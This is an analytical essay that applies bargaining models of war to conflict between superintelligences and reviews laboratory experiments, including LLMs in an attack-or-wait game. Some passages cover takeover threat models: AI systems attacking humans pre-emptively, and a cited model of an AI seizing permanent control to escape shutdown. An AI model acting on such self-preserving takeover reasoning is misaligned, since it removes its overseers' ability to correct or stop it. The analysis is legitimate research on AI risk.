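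A rival that can make a final offer may refuse to use a mediator. Baliga and Sjöström show that when only the opponent's costs are hidden, no other procedure would give that rival more on average than its own final offer, even if the offer risks war. But if neither superintelligence could force a final offer on the other, they would have little reason to fight over hidden costs.

### Why no procedure can guarantee peace

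Some of the wars in the hidden-strength example are also due to B's power to make a final offer. When d is between 1/11 and 1/6, B would rather give A the share a strong A would accept than fight for certain, but it offers less in the hope that A is weak. A mediator could guarantee peace in this range by proposing the division that a strong A would accept.

If d is below 1/11, B would reject that division as well. A strong A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, and B puts its own at 0.5 because it doesn't know which A it faces. These add up to 1.1, so by the ε test, d must be at least 1/11.

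Baliga and Sjöström prove that in this situation every bargaining procedure leaves some chance of war, even if the rivals can sign binding treaties. Applied to this example, their method gives a minimum chance of war of about 47 per cent when d is 0.01. B's final offer leads to war 50 per cent of the time, so the best possible procedure would hardly improve on it. As d approaches zero, the minimum approaches 50 per cent, which would mean war whenever A is strong.

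The proof covers every procedure because any negotiation, however long, ends in either a division or a war, and a weak side can always copy a strong one, as in Liu's result. A procedure can therefore give a strong side a larger share only if claiming to be strong also brings a risk of war, which a strong side minds less than a weak one does.

Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, extend the problem to two rivals who both hide their strength. They show that if conflict destroys little enough, any contract between the two must leave some chance of conflict. They also find the exact threshold. Let S be the sum of the two sides' chances of winning as each would estimate them if it were as strong as it could be. A contract can guarantee peace only if

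d ≥ 1 − 1/S.

Suppose two rivals each have a 50 per cent chance of being strong. A strong side beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and two sides of the same strength have even odds. A strong side doesn't know whether its opponent is strong, so it expects to win 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65 per cent of the time. S is therefore 1.3, and peace is certain only if d is at least 1 − 1/1.3, or about 0.23.

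The same model gives the lowest chance of war that any contract could achieve in this example:

| Destroyed share (d) | Lowest possible chance of war |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 14% |
| 0.10 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 70% |
| 0.01 | 74% |
| Approaching 0 | 75% |

At the bottom of the table, where war costs almost nothing, the rivals avoid war only if both are weak. Only fighting can expose a weak side that claims to be strong, and fighting hurts that side only through its lower chance of winning. The contract can therefore deter bluffing only if a claim of strength almost always leads to war.

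Bester and Wärneryd also find that peace is harder to guarantee when each side is more likely to be weak. If each rival in the example has only a 10 per cent chance of being strong, a strong one expects to win 77 per cent of the time, and peace can be guaranteed only if d is at least 0.35. If the chance of being strong is 90 per cent, a d of 0.06 is enough. They compare this with the Roman writer Vegetius's advice that whoever wants peace should prepare for war.

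Vegetius's advice to prepare for war is less reassuring when war causes almost no loss. As d approaches zero, the lowest possible chance of war approaches 19 per cent if each side has a 10 per cent chance of being strong, and 99 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. Rivals who are probably strong can guarantee peace at a lower d than rivals who are probably weak, but they are much more likely to fight if d falls below that level.

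The results depend on both sides being risk-neutral. With square-root utility, a strong side that expects to win 65 per cent of the time will accept as little as 0.65², or about 0.42, of the stakes, even if war destroys nothing. Two such sides can split the stakes equally without either revealing its strength.

Knowing more about an opponent generally makes peace easier. Bester and Wärneryd show that, provided extra strength brings diminishing returns, greater uncertainty about a rival makes peace harder to guarantee even if the rival's average strength stays the same. Baliga and Sjöström add that equal strength is not dangerous in itself. Two rivals who agree that they are almost evenly matched can settle on a nearly equal split, but war may be unavoidable if they agree that one is stronger and disagree widely about how much.

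### What happens without a good procedure

The minimum chances of war are those under the best possible procedure, and the rivals may do far worse. Baliga and Sjöström consider two sides that each already hold half the stakes and choose simultaneously whether to attack. Strength is equally likely to take any value from the lowest to the highest, and peace holds only if neither side attacks.

Suppose the strongest possible side beats the weakest 90 per cent of the time, and a war costs each side half a per cent of the stakes. By the formula, every side outside the weakest 2.5 per cent attacks. Peace requires both sides to be in that group, so the chance of it is less than one in a thousand. The best procedure would make war much less likely, but the chance of war would still be at least 49 per cent.

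A moderately weak side's decision to stay peaceful matters only if the other side also stays peaceful, and only a weak opponent would do that. Attacking a weak opponent looks better than attacking an average one, so the moderately weak side attacks. As more sides attack, the ones that remain peaceful are weaker still. Baliga and Sjöström compare this process to a used-car market, where a seller's willingness to sell suggests that the car is bad. They conclude that if war had no cost, the process would continue until peace was impossible.

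A mediator can help by controlling what each side learns. Suppose A tells a mediator that it is weak, and the proposed treaty makes this obvious to B. B might then attack instead of signing. Baliga and Sjöström credit Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani with a solution, which is for the mediator to make a recommendation that hides part of what each side has told it. According to Liu, they found that a clever mediator can sometimes do as well as an arbitrator. But even an arbitrator can't guarantee peace when d is below the threshold, as long as both sides remain free to fight.

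Two superintelligences could use such a mediator only if both trusted it with their secrets and neither could break into it or deceive it. A human institution would have trouble meeting these conditions. An AI system that they built together might do better, if neither had tampered with it.

### Would superintelligences disagree about the odds?

An optimist might reply that if both sides expect to do well in a war, at least one of them is wrong. Superintelligences would presumably reason well enough to correct such errors, agree on the odds, and divide the stakes accordingly.

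A principle from the economist John Harsanyi supports this reply. As Fearon explains it, two rational agents with the same information should give an uncertain event the same probability. Robert Aumann later showed that, as a consequence, two agents who are rational and know this about each other can't openly disagree about a probability, because each would treat the other's estimate as evidence and revise its own. Both arguments assume a common prior, meaning the agents would hold the same beliefs if neither had private evidence.

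The models of hidden strength already satisfy this condition. Before A looks at its own arsenal, both sides think A has a 50 per cent chance of being strong. A then learns whether it is strong, and B doesn't. A's estimate is correct, and B's is the best anyone could make without seeing the arsenal. Concealment causes the war, so better reasoning by B would not prevent it.

Aumann's result describes what would happen if the two sides exchanged honest estimates. If A said that its chance of winning was 0.6 and B knew this was true, B would adopt the same figure and they could settle. But a weak A would also say 0.6, so B learns nothing from the statement and makes the same offer it would have made without it.

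Fearon himself doubts that hidden strength has often caused wars between states. If it had, we would expect leaders to have raised their estimates of an opponent's strength when the opponent refused to back down. He knew of no clear case of this in an international crisis, although leaders often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggests that states' disagreements about relative strength may come more from the limits of human reasoning than from secrets.

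That history is only partly reassuring about superintelligences. If human disagreements come mostly from poor reasoning, better reasoners should have fewer of them. But Fearon's evidence also suggests that human leaders, unlike the rivals in the formal models, don't draw every available inference from an opponent's behaviour. Superintelligences would probably be closer to those rivals, and in the models careful inference makes war more likely when fighting is cheap, as in the case where all but the weakest attack.

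Superintelligences might also disagree about who would win without hiding any facts. A war between them would depend partly on plans each side invents while fighting, and predicting those plans could be as hard as inventing them. Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar difficulty before the First World War. British leaders expected to win because of their financial power, and German leaders because of their superior technology and strategy. Each side's view of which factor would matter more can count as private information.

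In the same way, two superintelligences might study the same data but run different simulations, each knowing only its own results. They could also start from different priors if their developers had trained them differently. Sharing their work would reduce these differences if each could trust what the other shared. But when war would destroy almost nothing, the ε test requires almost perfect agreement, and even excellent reasoners might not agree that closely.

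### Why a rival keeps its strength secret

Fearon reports that before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 per cent chance if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means 95 per cent, the two estimates add up to 145 per cent, and a settlement would have been possible only if war had destroyed at least 31 per cent of the stakes.

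Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. Most historians who have studied the case think Japan was willing to compromise. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and Japan could have ruined its plan for winning by explaining it.

This kind of secret loses value when its owner proves it. Suppose A has found a way into B's computers that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and that war would destroy a share d of what they are fighting over. If A demonstrates the flaw, B will repair most of it and A's chance will fall to 45 per cent. B would then concede at most 0.45(1 − d) + d, while A could expect 0.6(1 − d) from fighting with the secret intact. A can therefore gain by revealing the flaw only if d is above about 0.13. If d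 is 0.01, A expects 0.594 from a surprise war and could get at most 0.456 by showing its evidence, so it keeps the flaw secret unless B can commit to compensating it before seeing the evidence.

Announcements that carry no penalty for bluffing don't solve the problem. In Fearon's basic model, the side making the demand asks for the same amount whatever its opponent says, and the risk of war doesn't change. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight, since Russia would have had reason to issue it even if it were bluffing.

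A costly signal is more believable because a weaker side may be unwilling to copy it. Mobilising an army is one example, but such signals often work because they create a real risk of war. Fearon notes that a rising state may even look for a fight to show that it is stronger than others think. Fighting would be a wasteful way to show this if war destroyed a third of the stakes, but if war destroyed almost nothing, it might waste less than any other proof.

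### How easily could they measure each other?

Goldstein argues that AI strength is unusually hard to estimate, but only some of his reasons carry over from a war against humans to one between superintelligences.

He points out that AI benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory, and that a largely digital war would have few precedents. Both problems would remain for superintelligences. AI systems are also hard to interpret, because their strategies emerge from training instead of being written by a programmer, and they can behave unexpectedly in new situations. A superintelligence might understand its rival's workings much better than humans understand today's systems, but it would first need access to them, and a rival preparing for war has good reason to refuse.

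Goldstein's other reasons are weaker when both sides are superintelligences. He notes that biological weapons may not work on machines and that AI systems make decisions far faster than people. Two superintelligences running on similar hardware would have similar weaknesses and could act at similar speeds. He also expects many humans to underestimate AI systems because they see AI as a tool, but a superintelligence seems unlikely to make that mistake about another.

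The danger comes from information that only one side has. As Goldstein acknowledges, when a war's outcome is hard to predict, it may be equally hard for both sides. If neither A nor B has any idea who would win, each may put its chances at 50 per cent, and they can divide the stakes equally. A superintelligence that doesn't understand its own strength has no private information about it to exploit.

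Some of a superintelligence's strength would be difficult to hide. A could count B's power stations and estimate B's computing power from the electricity it used. A would find it much harder to learn how good B's software was, or which flaws B had found in A's defences. Capturing a rival's computers intact would be the least destructive kind of war on Earth, and its success would depend heavily on these secrets. The outcome of a more destructive war, fought by bombing data centres, would be easier to predict.

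## How do power shifts and first strikes lead to war when fighting is cheap?

Fighting gradually reveals how strong each side is, so hidden strength doesn't explain wars that last for years very well. According to Powell, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. He cites Fearon's view that after a few years both sides of an insurgency usually understand each other's abilities and determination. A commitment problem can keep rivals fighting even when neither has anything left to learn, because one of them would later gain by breaking a deal.

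### Preventive war

Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but A's chance of winning will soon rise to 60 per cent and stay there. War would destroy a hundredth of the stakes. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 of the stakes. If B waits, A will accept no less than the 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594 it could expect from a war. That would leave B with at most 0.406, so B attacks now.

This is a preventive war. As Fearon points out, the declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. B may therefore attack even if it doesn't fear a later attack by A.

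A would like to avoid the war too, since it also expects only 0.495 from fighting now. It could promise to share the stakes equally forever, which would be better for both than fighting. But once A is stronger, it can demand 0.594, and B will do better to concede than to fight. Both sides foresee this, so B has no reason to believe the promise.

More generally, let A's chance of winning rise from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub>. If the rivals use up almost none of the stakes before the shift, the ε test applies with the rise as the excess, so they can keep the peace only if

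p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> ≤ d / (1 − d).

No shift in power is large enough to cause a war that would destroy half the stakes, but if war would destroy only a hundredth of them, a rise of just over one percentage point in one side's chance of winning is enough.

Historians and political scientists have explained many wars this way. *Putin's Preventive War* argues that the decision to invade Ukraine in 2022 fits this explanation, and lists China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as earlier cases. It is harder to show that fear of decline was enough by itself to cause a war. Fearon thinks Russia's growing military power made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but notes that they seem to have hoped at first Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

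### Early payments and slow shifts

A can't bind itself to be generous later, but it can be generous now. Let v be the share of the total value that arrives before A's strength increases. A could let B have all of it. B would then get v, plus whatever A left it after the shift, and a peaceful path exists if

(1 − v)p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> ≤ d / (1 − d).

This is a version of Powell's general condition, which compares the shift in power with the surplus from peace after discounting the later payoffs.

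In the example above, v must be about 0.15. If the stakes yield a steady income and both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year, the first three and a quarter years of income are worth that share of the total value. A can therefore buy peace if its rise is at least that far off and it gives B all the income until then. If war destroyed nothing, A could still buy peace, but B would need the first sixth of the value, or a little over three and a half years of income. This is difficult in practice because A would have to keep growing stronger while giving away everything the stakes produced.

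Patient rivals who want the reachable universe can't make such payments. Almost none of the value arrives in the first thousand years, so v is close to zero even if the shift takes that long. If the only loss from war is a thousand-year delay, d is about two parts in ten million, and a rise of more than 0.00002 percentage points in A's chance of winning would rule out peace.

A slow shift in power can lead to war even when each step is too small to do so on its own. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by one percentage point a month for ten months, from 50 to 60 per cent. War would destroy 1 per cent of the stakes, and both sides discount at 5 per cent a year. Each monthly rise, on its own, is small enough for peace. But only about 4 per cent of the value arrives during the ten months, so for the full shift the left-hand side of the inequality is 0.96 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.076, far above the limit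 of 0.010. B would do better to fight at the start than to accept all ten losses.

Krainin (2015) likewise finds that a relatively slow shift in power between states can cause a preventive war if it persists. He also finds that the war may come only after a delay. For instance, if A's strength won't begin to rise for two years, B can share the stakes peacefully until then and attack just before the rise.

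### The advantage of striking first

Even if the balance of power never changes, the side that attacks first may gain an advantage. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but prefer a quiet life to a gunfight. They would agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the agreement, neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings don't help, because the first betrayal may leave the victim unable to retaliate.

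In the bargaining model, let A win with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if B does. A will keep to a division only if its share is at least (p + f)(1 − d), since otherwise it would do better to attack. B needs at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d) for the same reason. These claims add up to (1 + 2f)(1 − d), so a division that neither side wants to break exists only if

2f ≤ d / (1 − d).

For evenly matched rivals with f = 0.05, each side wins 55 per cent of the time if it strikes first. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, each side needs at least 0.44 of them to stay peaceful, so A's share can be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.56. If war would destroy only a twentieth, each side needs at least 0.5225. No split can give both sides more than half, so at least one will always want to attack.

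Powell shows that a first-strike advantage also creates a shift in power. If A negotiates instead of attacking, B can strike first, and A's chance of winning falls from p + f to p − f.

The table shows how large an advantage from a power shift or a first strike can be before the costs of war no longer leave room for a settlement. It assumes that the rivals use up almost nothing before a power shift is complete.

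| Destroyed share (d) | Largest rise in A's chance of winning | Largest gain to each side from striking first (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 points | 50 points |
| 0.1 | 11.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 0.01 | 1.01 points | 0.51 points |
| 0.001 | 0.10 points | 0.05 points |
| 0.0000002 | 0.00002 points | 0.00001 points |

The effects of a power shift and a first-strike advantage add together. Suppose A's chance of winning will soon rise by 0.6 percentage points, and each side gains 0.3 points by striking first. If d is 0.01, the rivals could keep the peace if they faced only one of these problems. But with both, B could strike first now and A could strike first later, so the total is 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2 points, which exceeds the limit of 1 point.

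Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks such advantages more often narrow the bargaining range and make other obstacles to settlement worse. But his evidence comes from states that expected war to be costly. When d is very small, even a slight first-strike advantage eliminates the range.

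"Offensive advantage" can also refer to weapons that make total victory or total defeat more likely. Fearon notes that such weapons can favour peace between states that care most about survival, because they make war more dangerous for both. Risk-neutral rivals would not become more cautious, since only the average result matters to them.

A rival can reduce f by protecting the forces it would use to strike back. Suppose A and B have equal forces, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the forces that survive the first attack. Then peace requires d to be at least half the fraction of the victim's forces that a surprise attack would disable. If an attack would disable a fifth of them, the attacker's chance of winning is 1/1.8, or about 56 per cent, and d must be at least 0.1. If it would disable only a fiftieth, d must be at least 0.01.

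Superintelligences might be able to protect their forces well by spreading computers and power supplies over many sites, disconnecting some from any network and hiding others. But if war would destroy almost nothing, the protection would have to be almost perfect. With a d of one in a million, peace would be impossible if a surprise attack could disable more than two millionths of the victim's forces.

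### When the prize is a source of power

Rivals sometimes bargain over things that would help them win a war. For superintelligences, computing capacity is an example, because they can use it both to pursue their goals and to fight. If B gives A a data centre to keep the peace, A becomes stronger and can demand another.

Fearon found that even when concessions shift power, rivals with full information would keep the peace if small concessions changed the odds of winning a war only slightly. As Powell explains the model, one side, A, makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the other side, B, indifferent between giving way and fighting. B gradually loses ground, but because it enjoys what it still holds in the meantime, the whole process is worth as much to B as a war.

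War can break out when the only available concession would suddenly change the odds of winning. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, war would destroy a twentieth of the stakes, and A holds only 0.40 of them. A could expect 0.475 from a war, so it demands more. The only thing B can offer is a data centre worth 0.08 of the stakes, which would also raise A's chance of winning to 60 per cent. A would then hold 0.48, which would satisfy it at the old odds. But at the new odds A could expect 0.57 from a war, so it would demand at least that much and leave B with at most 0.43. B can expect 0.475 by fighting now, so it refuses to give up the data centre.

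The surplus from peace can protect B against such a jump, but only if B receives some of it. Powell finds that if the dissatisfied side, here A, also makes all the offers, even a small jump can cause a war between patient rivals. A then offers B no more than B could get by fighting, so B has no surplus to make up for becoming even slightly weaker.

Dividing the data centre would help, because B could transfer its computers a few at a time. B could also transfer something less useful in a war. If A wanted paperclips, for example, B could make and deliver them. But rivals that want resources on a very large scale will mostly want matter and energy, and almost any large transfer of these would make the recipient stronger.

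Rivals may be able to prevent a shift in power by bargaining over their future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't reassure its rival by limiting its future strength, as states do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. In his model, where both sides have complete information, shifts in power never lead to war if the rivals can negotiate over what determines their power.

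Suppose A and B each have 100 units of computing capacity and A is about to build another 50. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total, A's chance will rise to 60 per cent. A could give B 25 of the new units, so that each had 125 and the odds stayed even. Both would prefer this to a war. A better algorithm would be easier to share, because A could give B a copy and keep its own.

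This solution works only if B can see that A has handed over enough, and a secret improvement in A's software would upset the balance without any visible change. Chadefaux's result therefore gives good grounds for optimism about power shifts that come from data centres, which are easy to count, but much weaker grounds when they come from discoveries.

In all three situations, some deals are better for both sides than war. Powell argues that any cost of fighting guarantees that such deals exist, even when the advantage of striking first is very large. A and B could share equally for ever, leave each other alone, or transfer one data centre and make no further demands. If they could bind themselves to such a deal, none of these wars would happen.

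### AI against humanity, and states in a race

Goldstein expects shifts in power to be a particular danger between AI systems and humans. He gives three reasons why AI systems may become stronger quickly. They improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. They sometimes gain abilities suddenly, as Wei and colleagues found when larger models improved sharply on certain benchmarks. They may also come to improve themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next. Humans might therefore attack while they could still win, and AI systems that expected this might attack first.

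Goldstein's doubts about benchmarks suggest that a sudden improvement on one may not suddenly change who would win a war. But several sources of growth could combine to shift power quickly. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy's argument that a fast shift leaves the declining side less time to build up its own power, find allies or reach an accommodation.

Goldstein also describes bargains that would shift power. For example, AI systems might want the right to improve themselves, and humans might want a switch to turn the AI systems off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would allow a limited shift in power. But a limited shift need not cause a war. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, a peaceful settlement is possible even if one side's chance of winning will rise by up to 25 percentage points, which leaves a lot of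 room for compromise. Compromise becomes much harder when war would destroy little. Goldstein mainly proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) also finds that peace depends on the cost of fighting. It models an AI that humans might shut down at any time and that can take permanent control at a one-off cost. If the AI discounts future rewards by 1 per cent per period and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in each, taking control is worthwhile when it costs less than about 49 periods of the AI's normal reward. If the AI has nothing to lose by fighting, there is no stable peace, because humans who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first.

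In the model, a takeover always succeeds and the two sides cannot divide the stakes, so the model probably overestimates the chance of conflict. Saklakov leaves the case of several AIs for future work.

States racing to build the first superintelligence could face the same difficulty. The winner might become so powerful that no other country or group of countries could punish it for breaking earlier treaties. Its rivals might accept its victory if they were certain to get a share of the benefits, and they would much prefer that outcome to risking nuclear war. But they would have to rely on the winner's goodwill, so they might attack before it finished building the superintelligence.

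The destruction war causes protects states more here than it might protect superintelligences. If A's chance of winning a war would rise from 50 per cent to almost 100 per cent, the inequality allows peace as long as war would destroy at least a third of the stakes. If A's project had only an even chance of giving it such a lead, a fifth would be enough. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than that. A successful cyberattack on the leading project might destroy much less, so states that could confine a war to such attacks would have more reason to start one.

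### When both rivals are growing

In Goldstein's argument, humans expect to grow weaker relative to AI systems because the AI systems will improve faster. Two superintelligences might improve at the same rate. If both double their strength every month, their odds of winning a war stay the same, and neither has a reason for preventive war.

The two sides would have to grow at very nearly the same rate, however. Suppose A and B start with equal strength, each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, and A grows by 100 per cent a month while B grows by 90 per cent. After one month, A's chance of winning is 51.3 per cent. If war would destroy a hundredth of the stakes, that rise is too large for the costs of war to offset. After a year, A's chance is 65 per cent. The faster both sides grow, the more quickly a small difference between their rates can change the balance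 of power.

Superintelligences might cope with the speed of these changes better than human leaders, since they could also think and negotiate quickly. But faster negotiation doesn't make A's promises more reliable. It helps only if the two sides use the time to change what each will be able to do later, for instance by sharing discoveries before these affect the odds of winning.

Growth may also level off. Both rivals could eventually find the best computer designs and weapons that physics allows, and would then gain little from further research. If they also controlled similar amounts of energy and matter, their strength might hardly change for a very long time.

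Reaching that point could itself cause a war. Suppose A, now the declining side, has a 65 per cent chance of winning today, but B will catch up as A runs out of things to discover. A can expect 0.65(1 − d) from an immediate war. If it waits, B will be able to insist on 0.5(1 − d), leaving A the remainder, so peace without early payments requires d to be at least 0.13. If war would destroy less than that, A has a reason to attack while it is still ahead, even though both sides know that they will eventually be equals.

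## Do people and AI models fight more when fighting is cheap?

The bargaining model predicts more fighting as the cost of fighting falls if rivals hide their strength or if power is about to shift. It predicts no fighting at any positive cost if both sides know the odds and can keep a deal. In laboratory experiments, people fight much more than that, even when a deal would pay both sides more. They also tend to fight more when a fight destroys less, but the experiments that found this also varied other conditions.

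### Arms that add to the damage

The experiment in *The Costs of Conflict* varied the destruction caused by fighting most directly. Pairs drawn from 108 students at George Mason University competed for a prize of 100 experimental dollars (E$100) each round. Each student bought up to five units of arms, saw what the other had bought, and then chose to cooperate or fight. That choice held for the whole match, which lasted four rounds on average.

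If both cooperated, they divided the prize in proportion to their arms, but they paid for arms again every round. If either chose to fight, a random draw picked a winner, with each side's odds proportional to its arms. The winner took what was left of the prize every round and never paid for arms again. In one version, a fight always destroyed E$10 of the prize. In another, it destroyed E$10 for each unit of arms the two sides had bought. The experiment ran both versions with cheap and with expensive arms.

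| Price of a unit of arms | Damage from a fight | Destroyed share at average arms | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| E$10 | Fixed | 0.10 | 72% |
| E$30 | Fixed | 0.10 | 70% |
| E$30 | Grows with arms | About 0.40 | 55% |
| E$10 | Grows with arms | About 0.61 | 37.5% |

The students chose to fight about half as often in the bottom row as in the top one. But a pair fought if either partner chose to, so if partners' choices were unrelated, about 61 per cent of pairs would still have fought in the most destructive version.

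The cost of an armed peace explains much of the pattern. With fixed damage and cheap arms, a fight cost a typical pair E$40 of the prize over four rounds but saved it about E$230 in later spending on arms, so fighting was more profitable. When damage grew with arms, a fight destroyed E$40 of the prize over the match for each unit of arms. If arms were cheap, fighting saved only E$30 of later spending per unit, so cooperation was more profitable. If arms were expensive, fighting saved E$90 per unit and was more profitable than cooperation.

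The results therefore support Powell's comparison between the cost of war and the cost of deterrence. They are weaker evidence about a shrinking bargaining range, because the students could not negotiate over the division and had no hidden strength. The experiment also counted any loss in a match as zero, which may have encouraged some students to gamble when arms were expensive.

*The Costs of Conflict* also describes an experiment by Lacomba and colleagues in which the loser of a fight could destroy some or all of the prize before the winner took it. People cooperated more when losers had this power.

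### When the future matters more

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, held the damage from a fight fixed and varied how long the prize was likely to last. In their experiment, 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, competed in pairs for 100 points a round. Each student spent 30 points on arms in the first round, then chose to split the prize or fight for it at even odds.

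A fight destroyed 30 points in the first round only. If the match continued, the winner received all 100 points in each later round without buying arms, while a pair that had settled kept splitting the prize and buying arms. When more rounds were likely, the damage was therefore a smaller share of the total, but peace also required more spending on arms.

| Chance of another round | Share of total value destroyed by fighting | Share spent on later arms in peace | Average payoff to each side, settling / fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
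|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 20 / 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 40 / 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.45 | 80 / 155 | 66% | 8% |

Students chose to fight more than twice as often when the share destroyed by fighting fell from 0.30 to 0.075. But settling would have earned them more in every case if peace had required no further spending on arms, so they were responding at least partly to that spending.

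In the top row, the students had equal strength, full information and no future to consider, yet more than a quarter of choices were to fight, which cut the average payoff from 20 points to 5. In the bottom row, a third of choices were to settle, even though the average payoff from fighting was almost twice as high. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that risk aversion may explain some of the reluctance to fight. A risk-neutral rival that calculated correctly would presumably have fought less than the students in the top row and more in the bottom row.

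They also compare their result with an earlier laboratory test of Fearon's account of declining powers. In that experiment, players made take-it-or-leave-it offers in every period and paid nothing for arms. These players also fought more when the future mattered more, which fits the prediction about preventive war.

### Offers before a contest

*Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) let people choose their own terms, unlike the previous two experiments. In it, 288 students in Munich bargained over 549 points. If talks failed, the two sides fought a Tullock contest. In some groups the sides were nearly equal, paying 4 and 5 points per unit of effort, while in others they paid 2 and 7. Everyone knew these costs in advance.

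Unequal rivals spent less on each fight than near-equals did, as the Tullock model predicts. When the students made their own demands, average spending on a fight was 306 points between near-equals and 228 between unequal rivals, or 56 and 41 per cent of the prize. But 53.2 per cent of unequal pairs fought, compared with 26.9 per cent of near-equal pairs. In other groups, a computer proposed a division that reflected each side's strength, and the students could only accept or refuse it. The difference in spending was smaller in these groups, with 318 points per fight between near-equals and 282 between unequal rivals, and the two kinds of pair fought about equally often, at 33.6 and 35.9 per cent.

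The students fought more when fighting was cheaper, but only when they made their own demands, and Herbst and colleagues conclude that cost alone does not explain the pattern. An equal split was an obvious deal for near-equal rivals, and 46 per cent of those pairs agreed on one, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of unequal pairs. But giving unequal rivals a non-binding suggestion for how to divide the prize reduced fighting only from 53.2 to 51.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

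The students did care about their odds of winning. In another version, much stronger players refused an offer of 305 points 45 per cent of the time, when they could expect 330 or so from fighting well. They refused an offer of 427 only 9 per cent of the time. But weaker players also refused offers that were better than fighting. Slightly weaker players refused an offer of 122 points 62 per cent of the time, when they could expect about 108 from a fight.

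Herbst and colleagues suggest that weaker players fought because they cared about their standing relative to the other side, and only a fight gave them a chance to come out ahead. A superintelligence that wanted resources for their own sake would not have this motive, so the high rates of fighting in the laboratory are a poor guide to how often such rivals would fight. The direction in which those rates changed may be more informative.

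Other experiments test whether it matters that a deal is binding. In *Make him an offer he can't refuse* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2010), one player could offer the other a payment to avoid a conflict. Binding payments reduced conflict, although 30 per cent of those who received a binding offer rejected it. *Why can’t we be friends?* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2014) explains that in theory nobody should offer a non-binding payment, because the other side can take it and fight anyway.

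In the 2010 experiment, non-binding payments still left the players better off overall, though less so than binding ones. About half of that gain came from avoiding conflicts, and the rest from spending less on the conflicts that took place. People seem to keep some promises they could profitably break. Nobody knows whether superintelligences would, and the models of preventive war assume they would not.

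All these experiments involved small sums. Excluding show-up fees, average earnings were about $21 in *The Costs of Conflict*, $30 in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment and €26 in Munich. People should be closer to risk-neutral over a few dollars than over their lives or countries, which makes them somewhat better stand-ins for risk-neutral rivals. But participants also chose quickly, often in unfamiliar games, and some may have misunderstood the payoffs.

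### Language models in a security dilemma

Language models can play such games hundreds of times at little expense. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing. The game ended when an agent attacked, or after ten periods if none did.

The models received only a ranking of the outcomes. For each agent, attacking alone was best, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing. War was costly in that mutual attack was worse for both agents than peace. But the ranking did not show how much worse, and Chupilkin never varied the cost. The agents also had nothing to divide, so they could not make the kind of settlement the bargaining model is about.

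Each model played 20 games in each of four versions, making 320 in total. In the basic version, two agents could not communicate and did not know when the game would end. The other versions each changed one feature. The table shows the share of games that ended in war.

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three agents | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
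| Known end after ten periods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

The differences between models are as striking as those between versions of the game. In the basic game, Sonnet never attacked and GPT-5 almost always went to war, although both faced the same ranking. Chupilkin's review of earlier research on language models in war games also describes frequent escalation and large differences between models.

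GPT-5's stated reason for attacking was often caution. Being attacked while staying peaceful is the worst outcome, worse than a war in which both sides attack, so an agent that cares most about avoiding the worst case will attack. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse depends on cooperation being the safer choice, but in this game cooperating was riskier than attacking.

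When the models knew that the game would last ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. Several models worked backwards from the last period, when attacking is better whatever the other agent does. If both agents expect an attack in period ten, they may prefer to attack in period nine, and so on back to the start.

This reasoning depends on the size of the payoffs, which the models did not know. Suppose payoffs add up from period to period, and each side gets 3 for a peaceful period, 4 for attacking alone and 2 if both attack. An agent in period nine can attack for 4, or keep the peace for 3 and then get 2 from the war in period ten, for a total of 5. Peace can then last until the final period. If each side gets only 0.5 when both attack, waiting yields 3.5 and peace unravels from the start. The universal war in the experiment is therefore weak evidence of what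 the models would do if they knew the payoffs.

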